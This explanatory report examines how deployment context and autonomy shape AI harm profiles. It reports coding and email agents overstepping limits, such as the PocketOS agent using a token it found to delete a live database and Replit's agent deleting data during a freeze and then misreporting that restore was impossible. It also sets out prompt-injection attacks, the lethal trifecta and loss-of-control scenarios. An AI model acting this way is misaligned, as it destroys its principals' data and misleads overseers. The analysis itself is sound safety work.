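# How Deployment Context and Autonomy Determine the Harm Profile of AI Systems

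## What a harm profile is, and the four kinds of system compared

The harm profile of an AI system is the pattern of harm it tends to cause: whom it hurts, how many people, in what way, how badly, how fast, and how visible and reversible the harm is. Profiles vary widely. An image generator can be used to humiliate a student in front of a whole school within an afternoon, while one bad command from software that runs the valves of a chemical plant could injure a shift of workers.

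The difference comes partly from capability, meaning what the underlying model can do. It also comes from the deployment context, which is what people use the system for and the technical and institutional setting in which it works, and from autonomy, which is how far the system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Lawmakers who want strict rules for dangerous systems and light rules for the rest have to decide which of these factors to base those rules on.

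### Models and systems

An AI model is the trained network alone, while an AI system is that model in use, together with its interface, tools, safeguards and data. A model sitting unused on a disk harms nobody. The same model produces text for one reader when it runs behind a chat window, and can write to a thousand strangers and spend money when it has an email account and a company's payment details. The people who build and install the system choose what it can access, what it may do there, and how critical the processes it affects are.

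Those people often work for different organisations. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that OpenAI builds on its GPT-5 model for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users.

### Harm, risk and the dimensions of a profile

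*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) distinguishes harm, meaning realised negative impacts such as injury or financial loss, from risk, meaning uncertainty about whether and how such impacts will occur. Managing a risk therefore requires considering both likelihood and severity. A chatbot that often gets train times wrong and a plant controller that opens the wrong valve once every few decades might have similar risk scores, but their harm profiles would have almost nothing in common.

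An AI harm must also have a causal link to an AI system. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires that the harm "would not have occurred without the behavior of the AI". A crash caused by a delivery van's failed brakes does not qualify just because the van has an AI route planner. The paper separates tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify (a broken arm, lost income), from intangible harm, such as distress or a damaged reputation, about which reasonable people disagree. It also distinguishes harm that occurred from harm that could have occurred. Other definitions are looser. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which merges records from three incident databases, defines an incident as any event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, and a hazard as any event that could plausibly do so.

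Each dimension of the profile is easiest to see in a case. Those without another attribution come from Hoffmann.

- Whom it hurts: a scheduling algorithm at Starbucks served the company's costs, and the harm fell on shop workers, whose shifts kept changing at short notice.
- In what way: a fraud-detection model at the Dutch tax authority plunged thousands of households into debt and accused immigrant families disproportionately, as Hoffmann and Frase recount, so one system caused both financial loss and discrimination.
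- How badly: Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists a name-reading system that reportedly skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony, and a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke.
- How many: Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, also on Atherton's list, where a false face match typically puts one person in a cell.
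- How fast: in many of the crashes that US road-safety regulators investigated, driver-assistance software handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact.
- How visibly: an Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of the people on a disability programme, and neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit made them look.
- How reversibly: a platform can restore a wrongly banned account in minutes, while the effects of a stroke may be permanent.

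### Four kinds of system

Generative content tools take a prompt, such as text, a picture or a voice recording, and produce new text, images, sound or video. They directly affect the people who read, hear or watch the result. Any further effect usually depends on a person's decision.

Ranking and recommendation systems take a pool of existing items, such as posts, products or web pages, and order them using records of what people clicked, watched or bought. The order influences what people pay attention to, and through that what they come to know, buy or believe.

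Industrial control systems take in sensor readings such as temperature, pressure or flow. They act on a physical process by sending commands or target values to pumps, valves, motors and switches. If a plant runs this loop automatically, the output takes effect without a person reading or viewing it first.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, and each action it takes with a tool, such as running a piece of code, is a tool call. An offensive cyber agent takes in a goal, such as obtaining a certain file, and then whatever the target's computers send back. It outputs a series of tool calls and acts on computers and networks that belong to someone else.

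### Six mechanisms of harm

A harm profile describes damage without explaining how the damage came about. Hoffmann sorts the explanations into six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional.

Harm by design means that the developer built the system to do harm. Examples include autonomous weapons and "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, overwhelmingly women and girls. The label describes what the system is for, so it applies even to weapons that a military may use lawfully. In misuse, only the user intends harm, as when hackers working for North Korea, Iran, Russia and China used ChatGPT to prepare phishing attacks. The last intentional mechanism is an attack on the AI system itself, in which someone breaks into, tricks or disables it. Most attacks in the incident record took place in experiments and hurt no one. Those outside the laboratory are often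 "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model past its safeguards, so they tend to be a first step towards misuse.

AI failures cover errors, malfunctions, degraded performance and biased output. Hoffmann found at least eleven recorded incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty facial recognition. Atherton lists two more alleged cases, in Maryland and Florida, among the records added between May and July 2026.

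Failures of human oversight happen when a person who should catch an error does not. A testing company in the United Kingdom used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English exam, and required two staff members to agree before it rejected a result. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings, which should have made people doubt its accuracy. The reviewers classed more than half of the flagged tests as invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations based on those decisions.

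Integration harm, the least intuitive of the six, occurs when a system works as intended and nobody means ill, but the system is wrong for its setting. Chicago's police installed ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Because officers were busy answering those alerts, the police reached emergency calls later and made fewer arrests when they arrived.

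Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET staff had already reviewed in depth. Because those incidents were not chosen at random, and the database they came from had since grown by more than half, Hoffmann then coded a new random sample of 200. AI failure played a part in 89 of them, far more than any other mechanism. In 48, Hoffmann could not tell misuse from harm by design, because outsiders can rarely see which model a system uses. A fake nude, for example, may come from an app made for the purpose or from a general image generator that a user has misused. The difference matters for prevention because it determines whether a regulator should target the developer or the user.

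These counts overlap because several mechanisms can operate in one incident. Hoffmann also assumed that a company did not mean harm when the evidence left unclear whether it did or had merely ignored an obvious danger, which skews the counts towards accident. Many of the cases involve narrow, single-purpose software, and Hoffmann concludes from them that a model's capability predicts harm only weakly.

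### Why incident counts are not rates

Hoffmann's sample is a random sample of incidents in the AI Incident Database, not of all AI incidents in the world. The database is a nonprofit collection of reports of harms and near harms from AI, open since November 2020. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors group them into numbered incidents. The numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026.

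A rate needs a denominator, and the database has none. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things together, roughly like this:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

The number of incidents in a database can double because twice as many people use a product, because the product got worse, or because journalists took an interest. An incident is counted only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI had a part in it, records it and reports it, and the report is then picked up and accepted as within the database's scope. A chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral in English easily meets all these conditions, but harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may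 meet none of them.

Mengesha and colleagues illustrate the size of the gap with conversations about suicide or self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged the idea, or failed to discourage it, with a US user. The database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Only six of those twelve described individual people; the others were safety tests or stories that combined many cases. The researchers scaled OpenAI's published figures up to all chatbots and estimated that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Total conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million over the same period. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold while the estimated rate of bad responses fell from about 60% to about a third.

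The estimate of millions of conversations is uncertain and probably too high, because it applies failure rates that OpenAI measured on conversations it called challenging to every conversation on the subject. The researchers' own simulation gave only 59% weight to the conclusion that use had grown while harm per use had not. A bad reply is also much less serious than a death. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, there would still be thousands of conversations, compared with twelve entries.

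Editorial choices affect the count too. Atherton, who edits the database's roundups, warns that clusters among the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 do not measure how often harm occurred. A run of election deepfakes from Kosovo appears largely because Atherton searched the local press. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news automatically and lists about 17,600 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the database. It counts hazards as well as harms, and because it groups articles in four-day windows, late coverage of an old event can create a new entry. Merging the collections introduces its own bias. When it is unclear whether two records match, *Whose Risks Count?* keeps them separate, on the grounds that a duplicate is a less serious error than losing an incident by merging it with another.

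Some harms never become incidents. Hoffmann names the energy that AI consumes, students' overreliance on it, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. None of these happens to a specific person at a specific time, so reporters don't cover them as incidents.

### How the MIT tracker rates severity

The database records what happened but doesn't rate severity on a uniform scale. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds such a scale, using a large language model to rate incidents, and has now classified 1,600 of them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original procedure. The model first summarises all the reports on an incident and lists the harms in them. Then, in a separate request, it receives only that structured list and scores severity in each category. Mylius split the task because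 commentary in the press reports was leading to wrong ratings.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten come from CSET's work, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy. The three newer ones are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or can find out) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The levels rank incidents only within a category, so a 4 for privacy and a 4 for physical injury are not equally bad and should not be averaged. In Mylius's early spot checks, the tracker's rating tool was one or two points away from a human's rating on about a fifth of incidents. The tracker's team now reports that the tool agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the study supporting this has not yet been published.

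In the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which Giudici and colleagues analysed, 1,166 of 1,498 incidents were rated Negligible, the lowest level, for direct financial harm, and ten had the highest rating. Negligible includes incidents with no financial harm, such as a fake nude or a wrongful arrest, so these counts do not show that AI's financial harms are mild. The ratings also miss diffuse harm, as does the underlying database. In an earlier version of the tracker, for example, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page reported only one incident above Negligible for direct environmental damage.

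In the same export, malicious actors are the largest risk domain, with 567 incidents, compared with 314 for system failures and limitations. In Hoffmann's sample, AI failure was the largest category. Much of this difference may be due to classification, since Hoffmann counts biased and false output as failure, while the tracker has separate domains for discrimination (243) and misinformation (196). But the mix of reports has also changed. By the MIT AI Risk Initiative's count, the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and image, voice and video generators now account for around half of all reported incidents. Growing press interest in deepfakes would explain this trend as well as a real shift in harm would, and the tracker has no count of the images people generate, which would be needed to calculate a rate.

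## Deployment context: criticality, access and permissions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) singles out three features of a system's deployment context. Criticality is how much depends on the processes the system affects. Access means the channels and resources it can use to act on the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. Permissions are what it may do with that access, such as sending emails rather than only drafting them.

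Bengio and colleagues list these factors while discussing loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but the factors explain ordinary accidents just as well.

### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to maintain its order database, and the agent runs a command that empties the orders table. If the agent is working on a test copy, someone can reload the copy in ten minutes, but if it is working on the live database, the shop loses its record of who has paid for what. The model, tools and permissions are the same in both cases, and only the criticality differs.

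The sector in which a system is used is a poor guide to its criticality. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compare a military system that transcribes documents in an archive with one that helps to select targets, and class only the second as high-stakes.

If the agent had no connection to the live database, the database would be just as critical, but the agent could only print the command. Nothing would happen unless a person copied and ran it. Bengio and colleagues make the same comparison with larger stakes. Unlike a customer-service chatbot, an agent with access to cloud computing infrastructure has opportunities to start new servers or copy a model's weights elsewhere.

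The shop could also keep the connection but limit the agent to reading data. The agent might still misreport an order or reveal a customer's address, but a command to empty the table would fail. Permissions and access are easy to confuse because neither has any effect without the other. Stix and colleagues point out that a system that can open a social media site may lack permission to post there. Permission to post is likewise useless if the system cannot reach the site.

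### Apollo's framework and its degrees of loss of control

Bengio and colleagues' three factors closely match the framework that Stix and colleagues had published in November 2025, which consists of deployment context, affordances and permissions. Stix and colleagues use "affordances" to mean access, and instead of criticality they ask whether the deployment context is high-stakes. In their framework, a context is high-stakes when a malfunction would do severe damage and the setting is complex and leaves little time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research.

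Stix and colleagues would have preferred to start from capabilities, but they found that researchers disagree about which capabilities an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, which skills make up those capabilities, and how much of each would be dangerous. A deployer can restrict a system's access today without answering these questions. That is a good practical reason to work on context first, but it isn't evidence that context matters more than capability.

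The same paper sorts possible disasters by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the system from doing more and by halting any process it has already set off. Persistence is different from irreversibility. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. By that definition, a deletion that finishes in seconds leaves almost nothing to interrupt, even if the data can never be recovered.

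To see what people mean by "loss of control", Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 publications. They found 40 relevant scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate, and derived three degrees:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion, which is an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of national-level threats.
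- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. The other four scenarios belong here.

Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the upper two degrees and know of no real event that has reached either. They classify the deletion of a company's live database as Deviation, along with a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

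The scale is therefore too coarse for everyday harms, since an unwanted purchase and the ruin of a medium-sized firm would both count as Deviation. The graph behind it also cannot separate a brief catastrophe from a small problem that nobody can stop, because Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic cost as a stand-in for both of its axes, severity and persistence.

### Least privilege

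The principle of least privilege, long established in computer security, is that each user or program should have only the authority its task requires. Stix and colleagues recommend it for AI systems and add that whoever grants access should consider every action the access makes possible, including those unrelated to the reason for granting it.

An agent can have far more access than its task requires. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework from Singapore, gives the example of a connector for GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. The connector lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit new code, so a team that installs it to get summaries of the proposals also gives the agent a way to alter the product. Permission to run arbitrary code is broader still, since it covers nearly anything the computer can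 do.

Telling an agent not to do something does not remove its permission to do it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that a safety director at Meta let OpenClaw, an open-source agent, work on her email and told it to wait for her approval, but it deleted emails without asking. She attributed this to the agent losing her instruction when it summarised its conversation history to save space. The instruction was only text in the conversation, but the agent's power to delete emails came from its access to the account, which the summary did not change. OpenAI advises businesses that authorisation controls must remain effective even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

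*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tests how much damage least privilege prevents. The researchers gave agents built on small open models a series of tasks in a fictional shop's databases, with traps that the prompts did not mention. The agents did each task once with the login from the database's quick-start guide, which often had full administrator powers, and again with a restricted login based mostly on the vendor's security guidance. The researchers then compared the data before and after, ignoring the agents' own accounts of what they had done.

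On one database, Valkey, the restricted login reduced the number of trials that permanently lost original records from 48 of 432 to none. Nearly all those losses came from commands that wipe a whole database, which the restricted login blocks. The researchers' data layout made these wipes more damaging than they had to be. On PostgreSQL, a more conventional database, original records were lost in 21 of 432 trials with either login. The restricted login there still allowed agents to delete individual rows, as the vendor's guidance does, and most of the losses came from such commands. Least privilege removes only the permissions a job doesn't need, so it can do little to stop an agent from misusing the rest.

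### Prompt injection and the three-part combination

Some kinds of access are more dangerous in combination than separately. The best-known example depends on a weakness in how language models process text. A model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream, and it cannot reliably distinguish the two. If a web page contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. The programmer Simon Willison named this prompt injection. The user is normally the victim of a prompt injection, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

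*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI agent. The agent must have access to private data, read text that an attacker could have written, and have some way of sending information out. An email assistant meets all three conditions, so an attacker can email it a request to forward its owner's password-reset emails to another address and then delete them.

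The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. If the assistant sees only text that its owner wrote, the attacker has no way to give it instructions. If it has no private data, there is nothing worth stealing. If it can't send anything out, the attacker may still confuse it but receives no data. Ways of sending data out can be hard to spot, because even loading an image from a web address can carry data to whoever runs that address.

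In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, send out data without the recipient clicking on anything. The recipient only had to use Copilot, which then retrieved the email along with other material. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, records the case as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. Of the 285 records in the catalogue that come from research demonstrations or from vulnerabilities reported to vendors, five involved actual harm. The method of attack is well established, but it is unclear how often attackers use it outside the laboratory.

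When researchers reported such attacks, vendors usually blocked the route through which the data left, according to Willison. This restricted the system's access but did not fix the model's weakness. These fixes do not protect people who assemble their own agents from several tools, each harmless alone. Willison also distrusted products that promise to detect 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the message until one version gets through.

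Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions.

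The last of Meta's properties is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data out. Kaya and colleagues' experiment supports the broader version, since it shows that an attacker can destroy a shop's data without stealing any. In one task, the agent had to summarise five recent support notes, one of which contained an instruction to delete the shop's cancelled orders. Agents that obeyed it accounted for 11 of the 21 trials in which PostgreSQL lost original records under the standard login.

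An agent can follow Meta's rule and still do serious damage, because the rule deals only with attackers. Kumar and colleagues catalogued 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them caused real harm.

### How a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The case is unusually well documented because PocketOS's founder and its hosting provider, Railway, published accounts of it.

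Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it hit a mismatch between login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a customer's data. It needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The whole thing took nine seconds and deleted the live database along with its backups, which were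 stored on the same volume.

The next morning, a Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes in the provider's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer has all its data back.

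Permissions made this error damaging. The agent used a token with power over the whole account, which was unusual. If the token had worked only for web domains, or only in the staging environment, Railway's system would have rejected the command and returned an error message. Neither the database's criticality nor the agent's access was unusual, since the database had been just as critical the day before and a coding agent that cannot reach any outside service is of limited use.

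If the model had made the same error in a chat window, it would have recommended deleting the volume, and a person would have had to do it. Someone in a hurry might have followed that advice, but Railway's website delayed deletions for 48 hours, during which the customer could undo them. Only the API, which the agent used, carried out deletions immediately.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already create tokens for a single project or environment, but admits that the website made the broadest kind the easiest to get. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where a program can act but not which actions it can take. A token created to change domains, and restricted to the live environment, might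 still have been able to delete that environment's volume.

Whether lost data can be recovered depends on backups and ways to undo a command, which are part of the deployment context but not among the three factors. Kaya and colleagues tested their effect separately by running scripted versions of typical mistakes, with no AI involved, on four kinds of database. Without preparation, 68 of 80 mistakes permanently destroyed protected records. With the minimum backup that each vendor recommends, none did, though the test was lenient because the backup was always fresh. In their trials with live agents, another database, Cassandra, lost protected records in 62 of 432 runs under the standard login, and its automatic snapshots restored all of them.

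Earlier accidents followed a similar course. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools, deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. It wrongly told the database's owner, Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit then separated customers' development databases from their live ones, improved its restore function and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures all change the agent's deployment context. Kaya and colleagues recount that in February 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club and its automatic snapshots, and that Amazon's support staff restored the database from a copy only they could access.

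In all these cases, the owner got the data back because a copy existed where the agent could not reach it. Another owner was less lucky, if Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* is correct that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished television season and months of work. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collects 547 failures of coding assistants and finds data loss in 31% of them. Like other incident counts, this does not measure how often the assistants lose data in use.

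### Access that nobody meant to give

Deployment context often changes after a deployer sets it, although the discussion above treats it as fixed. For example, people switch off approval requests because they are tedious. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had done so because their coding agents worked faster without interruptions. Their computers also held credentials for the company's live databases. Two of the agents then issued commands to delete tables in live systems. No harm followed because the developers had created the tables themselves as temporary ones and meant to replace them, and the company did not treat the events as security incidents. On a different task, an agent could have issued the same kind of command against a table that mattered. This is a single anonymous example, so it doesn't show how common such arrangements are.

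Limits on access cost money and make a system less useful, so Bengio and colleagues expect competition to put deployers under pressure to relax them. Stix and colleagues doubt that their own framework will hold in the long run. As systems become more capable, businesses and governments will gain more by using them in high-stakes settings with broad permissions. A very advanced system might also persuade people to grant it more access, or find a way around the limits.

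Weak models already get around some limits in simple ways. When the restricted login stopped Kaya and colleagues' agents from emptying or removing a whole table to free up disk space, some deleted rows from it instead, in 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. The researchers had also planted an administrator's password in one of the shop's tables. Agents under the restricted login used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but few of them found it. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw the password in 70 trials and used it in 20, mostly to make a change that its own login did not allow. These models are small enough to run on a laptop, and nobody had told them to break any rules. The PocketOS agent similarly used a token that nobody had given it.

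A list of what a deployer has granted therefore doesn't reliably describe a system's permissions. A more realistic list would include every password and token the agent can reach, and everything each one allows. By that measure, PocketOS gave its coding agent the power to delete the company's data when somebody saved the token to a file.

Deployers also don't control some of the limits. PocketOS could have stored its token more carefully, but only Railway could add a delay to deletions, which it did after the accident. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) find that this problem grows as agents from different organisations interact. A company can control every agent in an internal system. It shares control when other firms' agents join under agreed rules, and has little control on the open internet.

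The choice of model still matters when permissions are identical, because it affects how often errors happen. With the standard logins, the share of Kaya and colleagues' trials that ended in permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across models and from zero to 15.5% across databases. Both ranges include trials in which only a backup copy was lost. The experiment covered only small models, so it can't show whether stronger ones would make fewer mistakes or find more passwords. Context limits what an error can destroy, but a capable enough model may get past those limits.

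## Autonomy: how much a system does before a person can stop it

A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. Its permissions made the deletion possible, and its autonomy meant that nobody had a chance to stop it. If the agent had needed approval, somebody at the company might have noticed that it was about to delete a volume.

### Autonomy and capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats this as a decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. An agent that can do almost nothing, because its only tool is a calculator, could still be highly autonomous if it processed sums in the background all day without supervision.

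Capability affects how much autonomy people give an agent, since few would leave one alone if it failed every third task, but it isn't the only factor. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of these stretches lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, whereas one would expect a jump at each release if capability were the only cause. Anthropic suggests that growing user trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed.

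Running time is a rough measure, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner. The longest stretches also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Still, Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That estimate measures task difficulty, so it can't be compared directly with how long the agent runs.

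### Five levels, named after the user's role

Engineers ranked degrees of automation long before AI agents existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who worked on remotely operated undersea vehicles, described ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone. SAE International, a standards body, defines six levels for cars, from 0 (the driver does all the driving) to 5 (the car drives itself in all conditions a human driver could manage).

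Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the user. To show that autonomy can change while everything else stays the same, they describe one agent at all five levels. At each level, the agent has the same model, computer and tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and the user asks how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

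- Level 1, operator: the user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report on request, and offers to complete lines of code.
- Level 2, collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. If the agent starts citing papers that don't exist, the user can take over its part at any time.
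- Level 3, consultant: the agent does the planning and the research, but asks which topics to explore further and checks its references with the user. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over the work directly.
- Level 4, approver: the agent shows its plan without inviting comments and picks its own sources and datasets. It contacts the user only when it is stuck, for instance at a login page, or when it needs approval for a consequential step. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm a format that it has already chosen.
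- Level 5, observer: the agent produces the whole report alone and finds a way around whatever blocks it. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch, but can't give it any instructions.

Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments such as simulations, and for material so complex that a user who intervened would introduce mistakes.

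The autonomy level alone is a poor guide to danger. A level 4 agent with access to a company's bank account could do much more harm than a level 5 agent that writes a bad economics report. Feng and colleagues also point out that two agents on different levels can be about equally risky. If one can earn money on the internet by itself and the other needs a single click from its user, the difference in risk depends on how carefully the user decides whether to click.

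### The levels of products on the market

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied these levels to 30 prominent general-purpose agents available at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications with tools, which mostly operate at levels 1 to 3, typically carrying out one set of actions and then waiting for the next message. The five browser agents, which click and type on web pages, operate at levels 4 and 5. For example, a user who has sent Perplexity's Comet a request can't easily redirect it until it finishes.

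The other 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Employees design an agent at autonomy level 1 or 2, choosing its triggers and actions themselves with some help from AI. Once deployed, the agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, starting whenever an email arrives or a database entry changes. The employees may therefore supervise it closely while nothing is at stake but be absent when it acts on real customers.

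Autonomy can also vary within one product. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at level 1 and the "deep research" mode of the same application at levels 3 to 5. They warn that users may not realise when a request will lead to consequential actions.

The researchers found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four products (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) could act autonomously but had no documented way to pause or stop them. The researchers relied on public information and did not test the agents, so some of these four may have an undocumented stop button. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment, so an employee might hesitate to intervene over a minor fault.

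### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula shows how autonomy combines with capability and context:

H = n × p × (1 − c) × L

H is the expected harm per day, n is the number of actions per day, and p is the chance that an action is harmful. The variable c is the chance that somebody or something catches a harmful action, or undoes it in time, and L is the average loss when neither happens.

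More autonomy tends to raise the number of actions an agent takes (n), because it doesn't have to wait for a person, and to lower the chance that an error is caught or undone in time (c), because people check less. A more capable model usually makes a mistake on a smaller share of its actions (p). The deployment context largely determines how much harm an uncorrected error does (L). It also affects c, since backups and delays give people a way to undo an error.

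Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent issues 200 refunds a day for a shop and a clerk approves each one. One refund in 100 is wrong, the clerk catches 90% of the wrong ones, and each of the others costs £100:

200 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.9) × £100 = £20 a day

The shop then lets the agent work without approval. It now issues 2,000 refunds a day while the clerk watches a screen and catches only 30% of the errors:

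2,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.3) × £100 = £1,400 a day

The harm is 70 times as great. The larger number of refunds, which the shop presumably wanted, multiplies it by ten, and weaker checking multiplies it by seven. To cancel out the increase with a better model, the shop would need to cut the error rate from one in 100 to one in 7,000.

Now suppose that the agent returns to 200 approved actions a day, but makes bank transfers on which an uncaught error costs £1 million:

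200 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.9) × £1,000,000 = £200,000 a day

On most days nothing would go wrong, but about every fifth day the firm would lose a million pounds. This agent is less autonomous than the one that issues refunds without approval, yet it does over 140 times as much harm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for banks, makes a similar comparison. Judging systems by their actions alone, it considers a fully autonomous agent that can only read data less risky than an assistant that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval. It adds that access to sensitive data can make the read-only agent much riskier.

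### Where the formula fails

The formula gives an average, so it doesn't show whether errors come one at a time or all together. Many companies now build large numbers of agents on one shared platform. Hsu and colleagues warn that a compromised tool or an overly broad credential template on such a platform would affect every agent at once. Even if the long-run number of errors stayed the same, c would fall sharply, because a clerk who can deal with two wrong transfers in a day can't deal with 2,000 in an hour.

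The formula is also less reliable when someone attacks the agent. The value of p describes how often the agent makes mistakes in ordinary use, but an attacker who hides instructions in a web page chooses the mistake and can look for one that reviewers tend to miss. A low error rate in past use is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will behave under attack.

Rare extreme losses make L hard to estimate. The agent in the first example would have about 73 uncaught errors a year. If one uncaught error in 10,000 would ruin the shop, a year's records would almost certainly show only small losses, and the shop's estimate of L would be far too low. A bankrupt shop also could not make up the loss in later years.

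Some harms can't be counted as separate events. Hoffmann mentions students' overreliance on AI among the harms that incident databases miss. This overreliance builds up over months of homework, and no single answer is the harmful action, so p has no clear meaning here.

### Why people catch fewer errors than expected

It is easy to overestimate c, because any procedure with a human approval step looks safe on paper. A person who approves each action is "in the loop", and a person who watches and can step in is "on the loop". Both kinds of oversight can fail, but for different reasons.

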